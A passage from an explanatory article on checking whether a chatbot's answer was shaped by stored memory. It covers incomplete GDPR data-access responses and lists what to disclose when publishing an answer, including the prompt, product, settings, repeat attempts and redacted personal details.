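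The response may also be incomplete without the user noticing. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) compares data that two people obtained from large online services in 2018 and 2023. Amazon's 2023 response included 44 files that were absent in 2018, even though they contained data from that year or earlier. Apple had also left data out of its earlier response. Neither case involved a chatbot, but both show that a fact's absence from a response is weak evidence that the company doesn't hold it.

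Researchers can check whether a company's records are complete by requesting data whose contents they already know. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, used bots and donated data to test the records that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube provide, and found that TikTok's were the most complete. A researcher could do the same with a chatbot by planting facts in an account and checking which ones the company returns.

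Even a complete copy of the stored data might not show which parts of it the model received for one particular answer.

### What to disclose when publishing an answer

Someone who publishes a chatbot's answer usually knows things about it that readers can't find out for themselves. The most useful are:

- the exact prompt, and any earlier messages in the same chat
- the date, product, plan and model
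- whether the user was logged in, and whether memory, custom instructions, connected apps, location sharing or web search were on
- any personality settings, and the sources listed under the answer
- how many times they asked, and why they chose this answer
- what fresh sessions gave for the same prompt

A share link provides only some of this information, though it is better than a screenshot, which is easy to edit or crop. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link can be limited to a single response, so readers may not see the messages that came before it. Links also leave out the memory sources. A reader can continue the conversation in their own account, but this won't reproduce the original conditions, because the reader's memories and settings may affect later answers.

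Publishing everything in the account's memory would tell readers more, but most people won't want to. In the field study, only 78 of the 238 ChatGPT participants with saved memories agreed to share them even with the researchers. The answer itself can also expose personal details. Wang and colleagues didn't release the full text of the recommendations because chatbots often used such details to justify them. Anyone who removes a personal detail before publishing should say so and describe it in general terms, since it may be the best evidence that memory affected the answer.

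A short note is often enough, such as: "ChatGPT Plus, GPT-6.2 Sol, 3 December 2026. Logged in, memory on, no custom instructions or connected apps, default personality, location sharing and web search off. New chat, asked once; no sources listed. The answer named a café I had mentioned in March. Ten unpersonalised temporary chats with the same prompt did not name it." Up to about a quarter of unpersonalised answers might still name the café, so the ten chats alone don't rule out coincidence. Coincidence is much less likely if the café is small and far from any tourist route.
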